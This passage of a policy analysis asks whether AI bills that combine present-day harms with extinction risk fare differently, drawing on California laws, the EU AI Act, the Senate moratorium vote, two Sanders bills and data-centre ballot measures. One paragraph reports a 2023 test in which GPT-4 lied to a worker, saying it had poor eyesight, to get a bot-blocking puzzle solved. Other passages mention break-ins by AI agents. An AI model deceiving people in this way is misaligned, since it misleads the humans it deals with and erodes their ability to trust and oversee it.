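In these four cases, a bill's outcome depended on how much it required of companies, not on which harm it addressed. All four kept the two kinds of claim apart, so they cannot show how a mixed bill would have done. But they count against the theory that SB 1047 failed because catastrophe sounded far-fetched, and that equally strict rules on a visible harm would have passed. AB 1064 also failed, even though there were documented deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots.

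California still uses separate measures for the two. In May 2026 Newsom issued an order on AI and jobs. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) said that other states had by then copied SB 53.

### Two sets of rules in one European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both subjects with separate rules. One set applies to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims or assists the police. Companies must, among other things, check the data behind these systems for biases that could lead to discrimination. Another set applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

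The Act does not separate the two completely. Its introductory recitals list harmful bias and disinformation as possible systemic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Discrimination can therefore fall under either set of rules, depending on whether it comes from a particular hiring tool or spreads widely through a very capable model. The category is broad, but it does not conflate these risks, because the recitals do not treat bias as evidence that a model will escape control.

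The EU AI Act's rules on uses of AI and its rules on general-purpose models had different opponents. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators developed those later, largely after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding obligations for the models, arguing that the law should regulate uses and let developers follow codes of conduct. They also had European developers to protect, including France's Mistral. Civil rights groups objected to exceptions for police and migration authorities in the rules on uses. Neither objection was to covering both subjects in one law, and both sets of rules passed.

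The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. The proposal would delay protection against discrimination, which a defender of the distraction hypothesis could cite as support. But the Commission's stated reason was that the necessary technical standards were not ready, and European businesses had been pressing for relief from regulation so that they could compete. The high-risk rules also affect far more companies than the rules for the most powerful models, so many more had a reason to ask for a delay.

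### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

People worried about very different harms from AI together defeated a moratorium on state AI laws in the US Senate. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version of the moratorium. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, children's advocates, musicians who feared imitations of their voices, and groups concerned about catastrophic risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment to remove it and emphasised the protection of children and artists.

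This coalition brought together people with both concerns without having to mix the claims. A musician and someone who feared extinction could want the same vote for different reasons, as in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend. Agreement was also unusually easy because members only had to defend the states' power to regulate, and did not have to choose between a law on voice imitation and one on dangerous models.

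The margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned it. Once the provision was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. Many Republicans also disliked Washington overriding the states, and could have opposed the moratorium for that reason even if they had no worries about AI.

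### Two bills by Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried both mixing and separating the two kinds of claim. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, is the clearest example of a bill that mixes them. It begins with a list of warnings by prominent people, in which Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" comes directly before an item about a Louisiana data centre that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The bill also quotes the four questions from the 2023 pause letter.

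The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, announced by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had met a long list of conditions. Federal officials would have to review AI products to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". New laws would also have to share AI's profits with the public, keep data centres from raising electricity bills and guarantee union jobs at them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the aim as ending a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet".

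The bill's moratorium ends only when laws meet every condition, so someone who fears extinction but opposes union requirements cannot support the safety review without also supporting those requirements. Mixing the two claims may also make a bill easier to attack, because opponents can argue about jobs and taxes and ignore the rest. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a moratorium would eliminate jobs, reduce local tax revenue and raise costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. But it would presumably have said the same about a bill that never mentioned extinction.

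In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to restrict AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had made safety rules. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the recent break-ins and the danger of AI-designed viruses, but not jobs or data centres.

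The sponsors made their case about jobs elsewhere. Earlier in the year, Casar had urged Democrats to be "AI populists" on the side of working people (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In June, Sanders introduced a separate bill to tax the largest AI companies' stock and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. So the two men campaigned on both kinds of claim but kept them apart in legislation.

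| | Data centre bill, March 2026 | Superintelligence bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms cited | Jobs, surveillance, electricity use, extinction | Loss of control, bioweapons |
| Main remedy | Stop building AI data centres | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| What would end the halt | Laws on safety, profits, bills, the environment and labour | Safety rules and a review process; the ban would remain |
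| Typical objection | Lost jobs and tax revenue | Too drastic, especially without China |
| By early December 2026 | Not law | Not law |

The second bill left out present-day harms but still drew criticism. Axios reported the familiar objection that warnings about superintelligence are hype. Other critics disliked the remedy. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence, praised them but wanted "a more measured approach". But individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

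The superintelligence bill would also affect existing systems, because it would ban AI with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker it was a person with poor eyesight to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Read literally, the ban might cover even a model that old, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to oppose it whatever they think of the extinction risk.

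Sanders introduced both bills within six months, but comparing them is not a fair test of mixing present-day harms with extinction claims, because they propose different remedies and the second followed the break-ins by AI agents. He unveiled the second bill's details on 23 September, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress where even modest AI bills had stalled, and Trump opposed greater oversight. A much more modest proposal by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would direct a federal agency to write voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

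### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to data centres has united people who agree on little else. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both opposed them, and the two men attended the same AI conference in September. By March, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums and 12 states were considering them.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Eight weeks of prominent extinction warnings before the vote had not distracted these voters from a present-day harm. But the campaigners had two advantages unrelated to leaving extinction out of their argument. The measures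 concerned buildings near voters' homes, and local governments had the power to act.

The congressional elections on the same day are harder to interpret. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses, which may make AI legislation more likely from January, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. AI probably did not decide many votes outside local contests, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. The Democrats' win is therefore poor evidence that voters preferred one way of talking about AI to another.

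### Why a few cases cannot settle the question

Almost every law described here addresses the two kinds of harm separately, but this doesn't show that separation helps a bill pass. Legislators usually write bills on a single subject anyway, and California's constitution requires it. If 95 out of 100 AI bills had one purpose and five mixed several, and one in five of each type passed, 19 of the 20 resulting laws would have one purpose even though mixing made no difference.

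American state legislatures consider more than a thousand AI bills a year, enough to properly compare mixed bills with single-purpose bills that are otherwise similar. For each bill, researchers could record which harms it covers, whether it ties them together, what it would cost companies and how much companies spent opposing it. They would also have to allow for politicians who write sweeping bills to make a point, knowing that the bills will fail. Otherwise, mixing would appear to have caused those defeats.

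Amendments can reveal more than a final vote about why a bill met opposition, because they show what legislators gave up to win support. If opponents objected to extreme claims or to mixing the two kinds of harm, we would expect sponsors to remove the passages about one kind. When legislators tried to satisfy SB 53's opponents, they gave up audits, penalties and reporting duties but kept the bill's focus on catastrophic risk.
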